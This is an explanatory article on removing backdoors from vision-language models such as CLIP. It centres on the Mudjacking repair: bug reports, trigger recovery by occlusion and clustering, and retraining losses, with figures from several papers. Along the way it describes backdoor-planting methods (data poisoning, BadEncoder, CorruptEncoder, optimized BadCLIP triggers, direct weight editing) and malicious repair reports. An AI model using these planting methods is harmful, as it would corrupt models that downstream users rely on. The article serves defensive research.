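# Removing a backdoor from a vision-language model by adjusting its parameters after a triggered input is caught

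## Backdoors in vision-language models and how a repair is measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with both images and text. It can match a photograph to a caption, sort pictures into named categories, or answer a question about what a picture shows. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model. The model works normally on ordinary images, but gives an answer the attacker chose in advance when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a plain white square in one corner or noise too faint to notice. A repair changes the trained model's parameters (its weights) to remove the backdoor.

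Backdoors are older than today's vision-language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on them. Its accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%, so a customer who checked it on a private set of test images would probably have accepted it. The basic difficulty is that normal testing does not reveal a backdoor, and the first sign of one may well be a strange mistake once the model is in use.

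### CLIP and what people build on it

Much of the research on repair uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a feature vector, a list of numbers, and similar inputs should get similar vectors. Both encoders produce vectors with the same number of entries, so one can compare an image directly with a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

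Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step they took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs, computed the similarity of every image with every text, and adjusted the image and text encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. The captions served as labels, so nobody had to sort the images into categories.

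The trained model can classify images for a task it has never had labelled examples for, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence tᵢ into a vector g(tᵢ). The image encoder turns the picture x into f(x). The probability of class i is then

p(i | x) = exp(sim(f(x), g(tᵢ)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(f(x), g(tⱼ)) / τ)

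where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant, learned in training, that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The predicted label is simply the sentence closest to the picture. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

CLIP's image encoder is also useful by itself. A developer can run labelled images through it and train a small downstream classifier on the resulting feature vectors, without changing the encoder. In *Mudjacking*, Liu, Reiter and Gong (2024) consider a cloud service where the provider holds the encoder's weights and clients send in images and get feature vectors back.

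Generative vision-language models, such as LLaVA, write text about a picture and also contain an image encoder. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *TrojanMaxxing*. The encoder splits the image into patches, and a connector converts the patches' features into tokens. A language model then takes these tokens together with those of the user's text and writes the answer. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) note in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* that CLIP's image encoders are a key component of such models.

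### How a backdoor gets in

The easiest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. Web-scale collections of captioned images get no human review, so an attacker can post doctored pairs online for someone to scrape. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put the same small patch on a variety of pictures and paired them with captions that mention the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered images to receive. Training then moves the vector of any image with the patch towards the vectors of those captions.

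Training could instead move the captions' vectors towards the pictures' vectors and leave the image encoder clean, which would defeat the attack. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, since changing the vector of one recurring patch is easier than changing the vectors of many sentences. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, about 300 images in 3 million, gave a 50% success rate against zero-shot classification. Pairs of pictures with the patch had a similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

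Later experiments poison more of the data. The standard set-up in *CleanCLIP* (2023) has 1,500 triggered images in the same 3-million-pair dataset. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect attack success with 0.3% of the data poisoned and no loss of performance on clean images.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in an encoder trained without captions. Some encoders train on pictures alone, by giving similar vectors to two random crops of the same picture. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CorruptEncoder, an attack that exploits this cropping. The attacker pastes the trigger and an object from the target class next to each other on an unrelated background. When one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, training makes their vectors more similar. With three pictures of the target class and 0.5%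 of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 96.2% of triggered images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but on only 72.1% in a pet-breed task.

An attacker with a finished encoder can add a backdoor without touching the original training data. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) starts from a clean encoder and trains it further to give triggered images vectors close to those of a few target-class pictures, while keeping the vectors of clean images unchanged. The attacker might be a dishonest provider, or a third party who downloads a good encoder and republishes the altered one. In one test with traffic signs, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and in most of the experiments downstream classifiers lost no more than 1% of their accuracy.

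An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the weights directly, an option Gu and colleagues mentioned in 2017. Dabholkar and colleagues showed that by November 2026, AI agents could do this in vision-language models without any training.

Attacks that go through the image encoder have much the same result whichever method the attacker used. The encoder gives triggered pictures vectors that belong to the target class. Classifiers built on the encoder inherit the backdoor because they receive only its vectors. Even if a classifier is trained on clean data with correct labels and learns which region of the feature space corresponds to the target class, such as "stop sign", the encoder will still put every triggered picture in that region.

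Downstream classifiers do not always inherit an encoder's backdoor. A classifier can output the attacker's label only if its task includes that class. Carlini and Terzis also found that zero-shot classification could be vulnerable while a classifier trained on the same encoder's features was not, and they did not determine why.

### The attacks used to test repairs

Papers on repair test their methods against a small set of known attacks. Some of these attacks are named for the way the backdoor is planted, as with BadEncoder, CorruptEncoder and "Carlini and Terzis". BadNets, Blended and WaNet, as these papers use the names, are kinds of trigger, and an attacker can plant any of them by poisoning.

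- **BadNets** uses a small patch. Abdelraheem and colleagues put a random square at a random place in the image.
- **Blended** spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. It goes back to Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who needed only about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000 to backdoor a face-recognition system.
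- **WaNet** warps the picture slightly, so there is no added patch or overlay to look for.
- **BadCLIP** uses a patch that the attacker has optimised against CLIP itself.

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the hardest of the four to deal with. It adjusts the patch until pictures that carry it already have vectors close to those of the target class's captions and real pictures. Planting the backdoor then takes only a small change in the weights, which makes it harder to detect. The attack also makes the most common countermeasure less effective. This is clean-data fine-tuning, or further training on trigger-free data to try to overwrite the backdoor. If the target class is banana, the trigger resembles a banana in feature space, so training on real pictures of bananas does little to weaken the trigger's link to that class.

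Two attacks are called BadCLIP. Abdelraheem and colleagues use the one by Liang and colleagues in their repair experiments. The other, by Bai, Gao and colleagues, leaves CLIP's weights frozen and hides the backdoor in a small add-on network that generates the text prompts.

### Before and after deployment

Liu and colleagues sort defences by when they act. A defence before deployment aims to produce a clean model, either by searching the training data for poison, as *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) does for CLIP, or by changing the training. Zhang and colleagues changed the training by taking the two crops from neighbouring parts of the picture, so that they rarely separate the object from the trigger. This weakened the attack, but it also made the encoder worse.

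A defence used after deployment assumes that an attack has got past earlier defences. Detectors catch triggered inputs as they arrive, while other methods use inputs already caught to repair the model. Neither stage replaces the other, and Liu and colleagues recommend both.

What follows concerns a defender at the later stage, when the model is in use and a person or a detector has flagged one image as wrongly handled and possibly triggered. The defender has the model's weights, a collection of clean images, and the flagged image, which may arrive in a bug report with a correctly classified image of the same class.

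The defender has no clean copy of the model and no list of the poisoned training pairs, and does not know what the trigger looks like. Retraining from scratch is rarely an option. Radford and colleagues needed 12 days on 256 GPUs to train their largest vision transformer, and retraining on data that still contains the poison would put the backdoor back.

The two main lines of repair research make somewhat different assumptions about what data the defender has. Liu and colleagues give the defender one bug report and a set of unlabelled clean images; for OpenAI's CLIP they used 50,000 from ImageNet. Abdelraheem and colleagues study one defender who has a small set of examples with the true trigger, and another who has only clean data. A defender with a single flagged image falls between those two defenders, because the image contains the trigger but the trigger still has to be extracted.

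### Three measures of a repair

Researchers judge a repair by three numbers.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. It should be about the same after the repair as before.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered images, from classes other than the target, that the model assigns to the target class. The restriction is there because a truck labelled "truck" is no achievement for the attacker.
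- **Accuracy on triggered inputs** is the share of triggered images that get their true label.

The third number is needed because a triggered image can stop being classified as the target and still be classified wrongly. Suppose a task has ten classes, the target is "truck", and the model is tested on 1,000 triggered images spread evenly over the other nine classes. Before any repair, the model labels nearly all of them "truck". Suppose also that the flagged image was a cat, and the owner of the downstream classifier retrains it on that one image with the correct label. The encoder is unchanged and still gives every triggered image much the same vector, so the classifier now labels all 1,000 images "cat". The attack success rate falls to zero, but only about 111 of the images are cats, and the other 889 are still misclassified.

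Liu and colleagues recorded almost exactly these figures when they tried repairing only the downstream classifier. The attack's success rate fell to 0.00%, and accuracy on triggered inputs was 11.11%, or one ninth. A classifier that gave every triggered image the same label would get the same accuracy, although they do not break the errors down by class. The table converts some of their results to counts per 1,000 triggered images.

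| Repair | Clean accuracy | Target class | True label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.46% | 998 | 1 | 1 |
| Classifier retrained on the flagged image | 34.86% | 0 | 111 | 889 |
| Classifier retrained on the flagged image and its own training data | 76.54% | 4 | 111 | 885 |
| Mudjacking (changes the encoder) | 76.59% | 24 | 734 | 242 |

Retraining on the flagged image alone is easy to recognise as a failure because clean accuracy collapses. Adding the classifier's own training data keeps clean accuracy intact, so that measure no longer reveals the failure. The attack success rate is under half a per cent, but nearly nine in ten triggered images are still misclassified. The attacker can no longer choose the classifier's answer but can still make it wrong. Ranking the repairs by attack success rate alone would put both of these failed repairs ahead of Mudjacking.

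A repaired model should not be expected to score perfectly on either of the two trigger measures. Mudjacking leaves 242 errors, but the same classifier gets about 234 in 1,000 wrong with no trigger present, and a patch may also cover part of the object. Accuracy on triggered inputs should therefore be compared with clean accuracy.

The attack success rate also has a floor, since a model with no backdoor will sometimes misclassify an input as the target class. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 0.4% for an unattacked encoder on a 100-class task. With only two classes, every error on a triggered input counts as a success for the attacker. In Liu and colleagues' two-class text tasks, the rate after repair was still 17 to 24%, roughly the ordinary error rate.

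Not every paper gives all three numbers. Abdelraheem and colleagues report only clean accuracy and attack success rate in their main results, so readers can't tell from a success rate near zero how many triggered images got the right label.

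## From a flagged image to a recovered trigger

Before changing any weights, a defender who has caught a triggered image has to report the mistake to whoever controls the encoder, in a form they can use, and someone has to work out which pixels caused it. *Mudjacking* (Liu et al.) gives a procedure for both steps that starts from a single flagged image.

Unless noted otherwise, their figures below come from one set-up, in which the attacker used BadEncoder to plant a backdoor triggered by a white square in the bottom right corner of an image. A downstream classifier sorts images into ten classes, and the test set has 8,000 images.

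### The bug report

Mudjacking assumes a cloud service whose provider may be hosting a public model that someone else trained. Each client trains a classifier on the feature vectors the service returns. The client sees the classifier's labels, so it is the client who notices when something is wrong, either by looking or with an automatic detector. But only the provider can change the encoder, and it sees neither the classifier nor the labels.

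When the classifier labels a picture of a cat "truck", the client can send the provider that picture along with a second picture of a cat that the classifier gets right. The misclassified image and its wrong label are of little use on their own, because the encoder does not handle labels and the wrong label does not show where the cat's vector ought to be. The second picture's vector lies in the right region, so the provider can compare the two vectors.

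Formally, write f for the encoder, c for the client's classifier, x for the flagged image and r for the reference image. The pair (x, r) is a bug report if there is a class y such that

1. x and r both truly belong to class y,
2. the classifier gets the flagged image wrong: c(f(x)) ≠ y, and
3. the classifier gets the reference image right: c(f(r)) = y.

The provider does not have c, so it has to assume that the second and third conditions hold. The first condition requires someone to know what the flagged picture really shows. A detector that only flags the picture does not provide that information, so in practice a person probably has to look at it.

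The client can send the feature vector of a reference image instead of the image itself. In one test, the client sent this vector with the flagged image, and the provider adjusted a random input over 100 steps to bring its vector close to the one it had received. The repair worked nearly as well with this synthetic reference image as with a real one. The attack success rate after the repair was 2.60%, compared with 2.39% for a real reference, and accuracy on triggered inputs was 72.11%, compared with 73.38%.

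Finding the trigger requires only the reference image's vector. The provider needs an actual image later, when the repair changes the encoder, and with it the reference's vector. A client with private pictures might prefer this arrangement, though it still has to send the provider the flagged image.

### Reports of other kinds of mistake

None of the three conditions requires a trigger, so an ordinary mistake also satisfies them. This classifier gets about 23.5% of clean test images wrong. Mudjacking does not distinguish these mistakes from ones caused by a backdoor, so the provider treats every report as a backdoor, extracts a supposed trigger and repairs the encoder against it.

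One mistaken report did little harm to the model. When Liu and colleagues ran the repair on an ordinary misclassified picture, it corrected the picture and lowered clean accuracy from 76.46% to 76.29%, or about 14 more errors on the 8,000 test images.

A provider with many clients would receive many reports of ordinary mistakes, and small losses in clean accuracy might add up. In a separate test, the client reported three triggered images one after another. Clean accuracy fell from 76.51% after the first repair to 75.31% after the second and 74.88% after the third. Liu and colleagues did not run the same test with ordinary mistakes.

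Adversarial examples are a harder case. These are pictures altered slightly to fool a model without tampering with its training or weights. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), the main practical difference is that an attacker usually computes a new alteration for each picture, while a single backdoor trigger works on any picture.

Mudjacking should be able to correct the one reported picture, but it is unclear what else it should correct. Liu and colleagues suggest the goal could be to correct either every example that the same attack would produce or every alteration up to the same size. They leave the choice and the experiments to future work.

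Before sending a report, the client can sort flagged pictures, for example by altering each one adversarially and counting the steps until its label changes. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises earlier work in which triggered pictures took substantially more steps than clean ones, and their new label was often the true class.

A more direct check is to cut out the suspicious region and paste it onto other pictures. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) does this with clean images and counts how many switch to the flagged label. A large region could cause errors just by hiding the object underneath, so the test is repeated with noise in place of the region's contents. If the region contains a trigger, it should switch many of the pictures, and the noise should have little effect. Across three kinds of attack, the method caught 96.22% of malicious inputs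 on average and passed 95.36% of harmless ones.

One of those three attacks was the adversarial patch, a sticker designed to fool an untampered model on any picture. It behaves like a trigger in the pasting test, so a positive result can help rule out an ordinary mistake but does not prove that the model contains a backdoor.

Nobody seems to have studied malicious reports in this setting. Liu and colleagues assume an honest client and leave open whether a dishonest one could subvert the repair. For example, a client could send a stop sign and a speed-limit sign and claim that both belong to one class, and the repair would pull their vectors together. A person comparing the two pictures would catch that, but might miss a subtler version.

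Research on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a model, suggests that malicious reports will be hard to screen out. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) crafted removal requests that cut a classifier's accuracy to 3.6% on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. None of the six screening schemes they tried could filter out malicious requests without badly hampering legitimate ones. For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes accepting only the name of the thing to forget, with no examples from the user. That would not work for Mudjacking, because the provider gets the trigger from the flagged image.

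### Finding the trigger pixels

The provider now has two pictures of the same class whose vectors are far apart. The usual methods for explaining a classifier's decision measure how much each pixel contributed to the predicted label, which the provider can't compute without the classifier. Liu and colleagues replace the label with the distance between the two vectors:

d(x) = 1 − sim(f(x), f(r))

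where sim is cosine similarity, as before. The value is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A triggered cat has a large d because the trigger has moved its vector to the region for trucks. The pixels that contribute most to d are therefore the likely trigger.

To find them, Mudjacking uses a method called occlusion. The provider covers a small part of the flagged image, runs the picture through the encoder again, and recalculates d. The score of the covered part is the amount by which d fell:

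score = d(x) − d(x with that part covered)

Repeating this across the whole picture gives every pixel a score.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Divide the flagged cat into a 4 × 4 grid, and suppose the trigger fills the two cells at the right-hand end of the bottom row. With nothing covered, the similarity to the reference cat is 0.10, so d = 0.90. Covering the bottom right cell spoils the trigger. The similarity rises to 0.70, d falls to 0.30, and the cell scores 0.60. Covering part of the cat's face has the opposite effect, since the picture now looks less like a cat, and the score is slightly negative. The full set of scores might be:

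| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Row 2 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Row 3 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Row 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.48** | **0.60** |

The provider still has to decide how high a cell's score must be for the cell to count as part of the trigger. Mudjacking uses K-means clustering to split the scores into a low group and a high group. One centre starts at the lowest score, −0.06, and the other at the highest, 0.60. Each score joins the nearer centre, so the dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.27. Fourteen cells fall below it and two above.

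The procedure then moves each centre to the average of its group, about 0.01 and 0.54. The dividing line is still about 0.27, so no cell changes group and the procedure stops. The recovered trigger is the group with the higher average, which consists of the last two cells of the bottom row, with their pixel values and position. The provider can then paste these pixels onto clean images to make training examples for the repair.

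With clustering, the provider doesn't have to choose a threshold by hand, but the method can miss part of a trigger. If the cell that scored 0.48 had scored 0.20, the dividing line would have been about 0.31 and half the trigger would have been in the low group.

K-means also returns a high-scoring group whether or not the picture contains a trigger. If every score lay between 0.01 and 0.12, K-means would still split them and the provider would still get a "trigger". Mudjacking did extract a "trigger" from the ordinary misclassified picture. Two cats can also differ in pose or background, which adds to d, so the method relies on the trigger contributing much more to d than those differences do.

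The same procedure works on text, with words in place of pixels. It does not recover a trigger made of faint noise over the whole image, and a trigger whose position varies requires a modified repair.

This kind of search can work without a reference image. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) also masks one grid cell at a time, but measures how far the image's own embedding moves. Other methods, such as *InverTune* (2025) and *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), reconstruct a trigger from the model without any flagged image.

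### How much the scoring method matters

Occlusion is one of four pixel-scoring methods with which Liu and colleagues ran the whole repair. GradCAM uses the network's late layers to produce a coarse map of important regions. A saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the result would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative signals to get a sharper map.

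| Scoring method | Attack success rate after repair | Accuracy on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2.39% | 73.38% | 76.59% |
| GradCAM | 3.42% | 71.44% | 76.47% |
| Saliency map | 11.88% | 61.72% | 76.58% |
| Guided backpropagation | 13.56% | 61.67% | 76.29% |

Occlusion and GradCAM recovered most of the white square, while the other two methods found only part of it. This partial recovery lowered accuracy on triggered inputs by nearly 12 percentage points. Clean accuracy hardly changed between methods, so a provider who checked only clean images would not notice that trigger recovery had been poor.

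Even occlusion does not give a perfect copy of the trigger. Liu and colleagues also tested BEAGLE, an older method that leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains the downstream classifier on clean pictures with the trigger pasted in. With the trigger Mudjacking recovered, the attack success rate was 5.22% and accuracy on triggered inputs was 54.33%. With the attacker's exact trigger, the figures were 3.47% and 58.91%. Errors in recovery therefore lowered accuracy by 4.58 points in this test, which is fairly good for a trigger taken from one image.

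More reports can improve the recovered trigger. In the test with three successive reports, the attack success rate fell from 3.43% after the first repair to 2.25% and then 2.00%. However, accuracy on triggered inputs did not improve (71.43% after the first repair and 71.10% after the third), and clean accuracy dropped by 1.6 points over the same period. These results give little reason to repair the same backdoor a third time.

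The ranking in the table is based on one white square and one encoder, and evidence from ordinary image classifiers is more mixed. Lin, Lee and Celik (*What Do You See?*, 2020) planted known triggers in 36 classifiers and checked whether seven scoring methods could find them. Occlusion did better when the trigger was always in the same corner than when its position was random. For a large square on one network, the overlap between the region it found and the true trigger averaged 0.54 in the corner and 0.10 at random positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Occlusion moves its cover in fixed steps, which may not line up with a trigger that can be anywhere.

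On the same network, gradient maps picked out only the edges of large triggers. This may be why the saliency map missed part of the white square in Mudjacking, though Liu and colleagues don't test the explanation. LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for many partly covered copies of the picture, most often found enough of the trigger to restore the right label. It gave the best results on 22 of the 36 classifiers, but Mudjacking's comparison doesn't include it. Methods that cover parts of the picture are slower than gradient methods, but the difference hardly matters for a single flagged image.

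Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found nearly the opposite ranking. Gradient methods generally located triggers better than GradCAM and its relatives, and more visible triggers were no easier to locate. They left out occlusion, which they considered unreliable and computationally demanding. Their results don't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, because the tests concern a classifier's label, not the distance between two vectors. But the results suggest that a provider should try more than one scoring method and look at what each recovers.

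### Using a segmentation model in place of the report

Everything so far depends on someone noticing the mistake. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) automates that step for CLIP with a method called EftCLIP, which compares CLIP's answers with those of FastSAM, a segmentation model that does not have the backdoor. FastSAM outlines the objects in a picture and can look for objects named in a prompt.

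The target class in the EftCLIP experiments is "umbrella". For one triggered picture, the backdoored CLIP's five best matches are umbrella, boat, ocean, river and water. EftCLIP passes this list to FastSAM, which locates everything except an umbrella, so "umbrella" becomes a suspect label. EftCLIP then crops out the regions FastSAM found and runs each through CLIP again. If CLIP matches a crop to a suspect label, EftCLIP clears that label. It adds any remaining suspect labels to a running list.

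Hossain and colleagues call the entries on this list triggers, but "umbrella" is the target class. EftCLIP does not identify which pixels make up the patch, so it does not give the defender a trigger to paste onto clean images.

EftCLIP was tested on 500 and then 1,000 pictures from each of two collections of captioned photographs, with the patch at a random place in each picture. It caught between 87.4% and 90.1% of them. The test included no clean pictures, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

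That gap is serious because CLIP can list something that FastSAM misses for ordinary reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of people and a horse, the comparison leaves both "field" and "umbrella" as suspect labels, and only the cropping step could rule out "field". But if a crop includes the patch, CLIP will probably label the crop "umbrella", which would rule out the label EftCLIP is looking for. This fits the finding that detection worked best with the patch in the bottom right corner, where it is less likely to overlap an object.

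EftCLIP scans a collection of images instead of relying on a person to notice the mistake, but the collection must still contain triggered images.

The method next collects the affected labels, which name the real objects in the triggered pictures, such as "boat" and "river", and counts how often each occurs. The text describes doing this for every picture caught, but the printed algorithm records labels only if FastSAM has also located an object whose name is on the suspect list. FastSAM located no such object in the boat picture, so the printed algorithm would record no labels for it.

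Hossain and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on clean image-text pairs, with more pairs for frequently affected labels and fewer for unaffected ones. They used 100,000 pairs for a model trained on 3 million and 250,000 for OpenAI's CLIP, and went through them ten times with the settings from *CleanCLIP*. This is clean-data fine-tuning with more carefully selected data. The table gives the results on ImageNet. TrojanAttack and TrojanNet are two other attacks with visible triggers.

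| Model and attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, patch | 58.40% | 58.20% | 94.60% | 13.87% |
| 3-million-pair model, BadNets | 19.04% | 19.42% | 99.94% | 9.70% |
| 3-million-pair model, WaNet | 18.54% | 18.45% | 94.17% | 12.30% |
| 3-million-pair model, TrojanAttack | 18.32% | 18.85% | 99.99% | 8.43% |
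| 3-million-pair model, TrojanNet | 18.56% | 18.72% | 99.99% | 9.32% |

Clean accuracy barely changes, which is the best part of the result. But the attack still succeeds on roughly one triggered picture in ten, and most of the improvement does not come from finding the affected labels. *CleanCLIP*, which does not use them, reduced the attack success rate to 17.00% on OpenAI's CLIP and 10.60% on the smaller model with BadNets. EftCLIP lowers those rates by about three points and one point, respectively, and keeps a little over one point more clean accuracy in both cases. Hossain and colleagues do not report accuracy on triggered inputs, so it is unclear how many of the pictures no longer classified as "umbrella" get their true label.

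## Retraining the image encoder from one reported mistake

With the recovered trigger pasted onto clean pictures, the provider has as many triggered examples as it needs. Mudjacking uses them to train the image encoder further, until the trigger no longer changes the feature vectors. (The name comes from a building repair in which workers pump material under a sunken concrete slab to raise it.)

The provider doesn't have the client's classifier and its clean images have no labels, so Liu and colleagues express the whole repair in terms of vectors. They set three goals:

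- **Effectiveness:** the client's classifier gets the flagged image right.
- **Locality:** predictions for clean images stay the same.
- **Generalizability:** the classifier also gets other images with the same trigger right.

Each goal has a loss, a number that gets smaller as the encoder comes closer to meeting the goal.

### The three losses

As before, f is the backdoored encoder, x is the flagged image and r is the reference image. The encoder under repair is f′, the recovered trigger is t, and v ⊕ t is an image v with the trigger pasted in. V contains the provider's clean images and r, and n is the number of images in V.

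The effectiveness loss compares the two pictures in the bug report:

L_eff = −sim(f′(x), f′(r))

It reaches its minimum of −1 when the vectors for the flagged cat and the reference cat point the same way. A classifier that gets the reference cat right should then get the flagged cat right too.

This loss has a loophole. The flagged cat's vector is supposed to move to the region for cats, but the loss would fall just as far if the reference cat's vector moved to the region for trucks. The locality loss closes the loophole by comparing each clean image's new vector with its old one:

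L_loc = −(1/n) Σ sim(f(v), f′(v)), summed over all v in V

Because V includes the reference image, the reference cat's vector has to stay roughly where it was, so the flagged cat's vector has to move instead.

The generalizability loss compares each clean image with a triggered copy of itself:

L_gen = −(1/n) Σ sim(f′(v ⊕ t), f′(v)), summed over all v in V

The loss is lowest when pasting in the trigger does not change the vector. Both vectors in this formula come from the encoder being repaired, so the loss depends only on whether they agree, and it would be just as low if they agreed but were both useless.

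The repair minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_eff + λ_loc L_loc + λ_gen L_gen

Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default, so the lowest possible total is −3.

### An encoder that gives every picture the same vector

The table compares four encoders, using invented cosine similarities to show how the three losses combine. The three middle columns give the similarities used in the effectiveness, locality and generalizability losses, in that order. The total loss is minus the sum of these similarities.

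| Encoder | Flagged and reference image | Clean images, old and new vectors | Clean images, with and without trigger | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | −1.25 |
| Only the flagged image corrected | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.30 | −2.23 |
| Same vector for every picture | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | −2.20 |
| Good repair | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | −2.86 |

The third encoder ignores its input and always returns the same vector. The flagged cat and the reference cat therefore have identical vectors, and adding the trigger to a picture doesn't change its vector. This puts two of the three losses at their minimum, but a classifier built on this encoder would give every picture the same label and get one in ten right.

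Only the locality loss penalizes the useless encoder. The old vectors of the clean images pointed in many directions, and no single vector can be close to all of them, so the average similarity is just 0.20. The locality loss gives the good repair a clearly lower total than the useless encoder, which would otherwise have the better total, at −2.00 compared with −1.89.

Liu and colleagues tested this by removing one loss at a time. They used the set-up from their trigger-recovery tests, with an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

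| Loss removed | Flagged image correct | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 76.59% | 2.39% | 73.38% |
| Effectiveness | No | 76.70% | 2.65% | 72.97% |
| Locality | Yes | 48.50% | 7.10% | 45.61% |
| Generalizability | Yes | 76.70% | 26.49% | 50.57% |

Without the locality loss, clean accuracy fell to 48.50%. The encoder had lost much of its ability to tell objects apart, though a complete collapse would have lowered accuracy to about 10%. The trigger had also lost most of its effect, since accuracy on triggered inputs was only 2.9 points below clean accuracy, compared with 3.2 points for the full method.

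Retraining without the generalizability loss fixed the model's error on the reported image and kept clean accuracy acceptable, but the attack still worked on about a quarter of triggered images. A client who checked only the reported image would think the repair had succeeded.

The case for the effectiveness loss is weaker. Removing it changed the three percentages by less than half a point, and the only visible harm was that the flagged image was still misclassified. But about 27% of all triggered images were misclassified without this loss, so the flagged image could have been one of them by chance. The loss does give the client who reported the mistake some assurance that its own image will be classified correctly, but nearly all of the protection for other images comes from the generalizability loss.

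Small differences in these tables may mean little, because each row is based on one randomly chosen bug report. In the earlier test with three successive reports, the attack success rate after the first repair was about one point higher than the full method's rate here, and accuracy on triggered inputs was about two points lower. The choice of report could plausibly explain differences of that size.

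### The training loop

The provider minimises the total loss by stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. The gradient gives, for every weight in the encoder, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make a copy f′ of the backdoored encoder f, and leave f itself unchanged for comparison.
2. Take a random batch of images from V, and paste the recovered trigger into a copy of each, at the place where it appeared in the flagged image.
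3. Compute the locality and generalizability losses on this batch, and the effectiveness loss on the bug report.
4. Change every weight of f′ by a small step against the gradient: f′ ← f′ − α∇L, where α is the learning rate.
5. Repeat with new batches, for 200 passes' worth of images.

In the default set-up, the provider has 50,000 clean images and uses batches of 256 with a learning rate α of 0.001. That makes 196 steps per pass, or 39,200 over 200 passes. For CLIP, Liu and colleagues used batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. If they also made 200 passes, that comes to about 312,600 steps.

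The bug report is a single pair of pictures, but it can have a real effect alongside 50,000 others because it enters the loss at every step, while any one clean image enters it only about 200 times.

The results changed little when Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes one at a time. The attack success rate after repair stayed between 2.39% and 4.15%, and clean accuracy between 76.04% and 76.91%. With 50 passes instead of 200, the attack success rate was 3.46%. Setting λ_loc to 3 or more slightly lowered accuracy on triggered inputs, and setting λ_gen that high slightly lowered clean accuracy.

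This tolerance is useful because the provider does not have the client's classifier and so cannot test which setting works best on the client's task.

### Results on CLIP

Liu and colleagues ran four tests on CLIP. In two, the attacker used BadEncoder on OpenAI's own model, and in the other two, the attacker poisoned the training data of a smaller CLIP model trained on 500,000 captioned images. The client's task was to sort images of everyday objects into ten classes (the STL10 dataset), read digits in photographs of house numbers (SVHN), or sort pictures into 100 ImageNet categories.

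| Attack and task | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Accuracy on triggered inputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL10 | 96.70% | 95.65% | 99.92% | 0.42% | 95.06% |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 69.93% | 73.35% | 100.00% | 3.48% | 69.13% |
| Carlini and Terzis, 100 categories | 51.47% | 49.26% | 98.22% | 5.03% | 41.53% |
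| CorruptEncoder, 100 categories | 48.44% | 45.92% | 94.40% | 3.46% | 40.27% |

Before the repair, accuracy on triggered inputs was at most 1.09% in all four tests. The flagged image came out right after every repair.

The result in the first row is close to ideal. The attack almost never works, and the model labels triggered pictures correctly nearly as often as clean ones. Clean accuracy falls by about one point, which is 84 more errors on the 8,000 test images.

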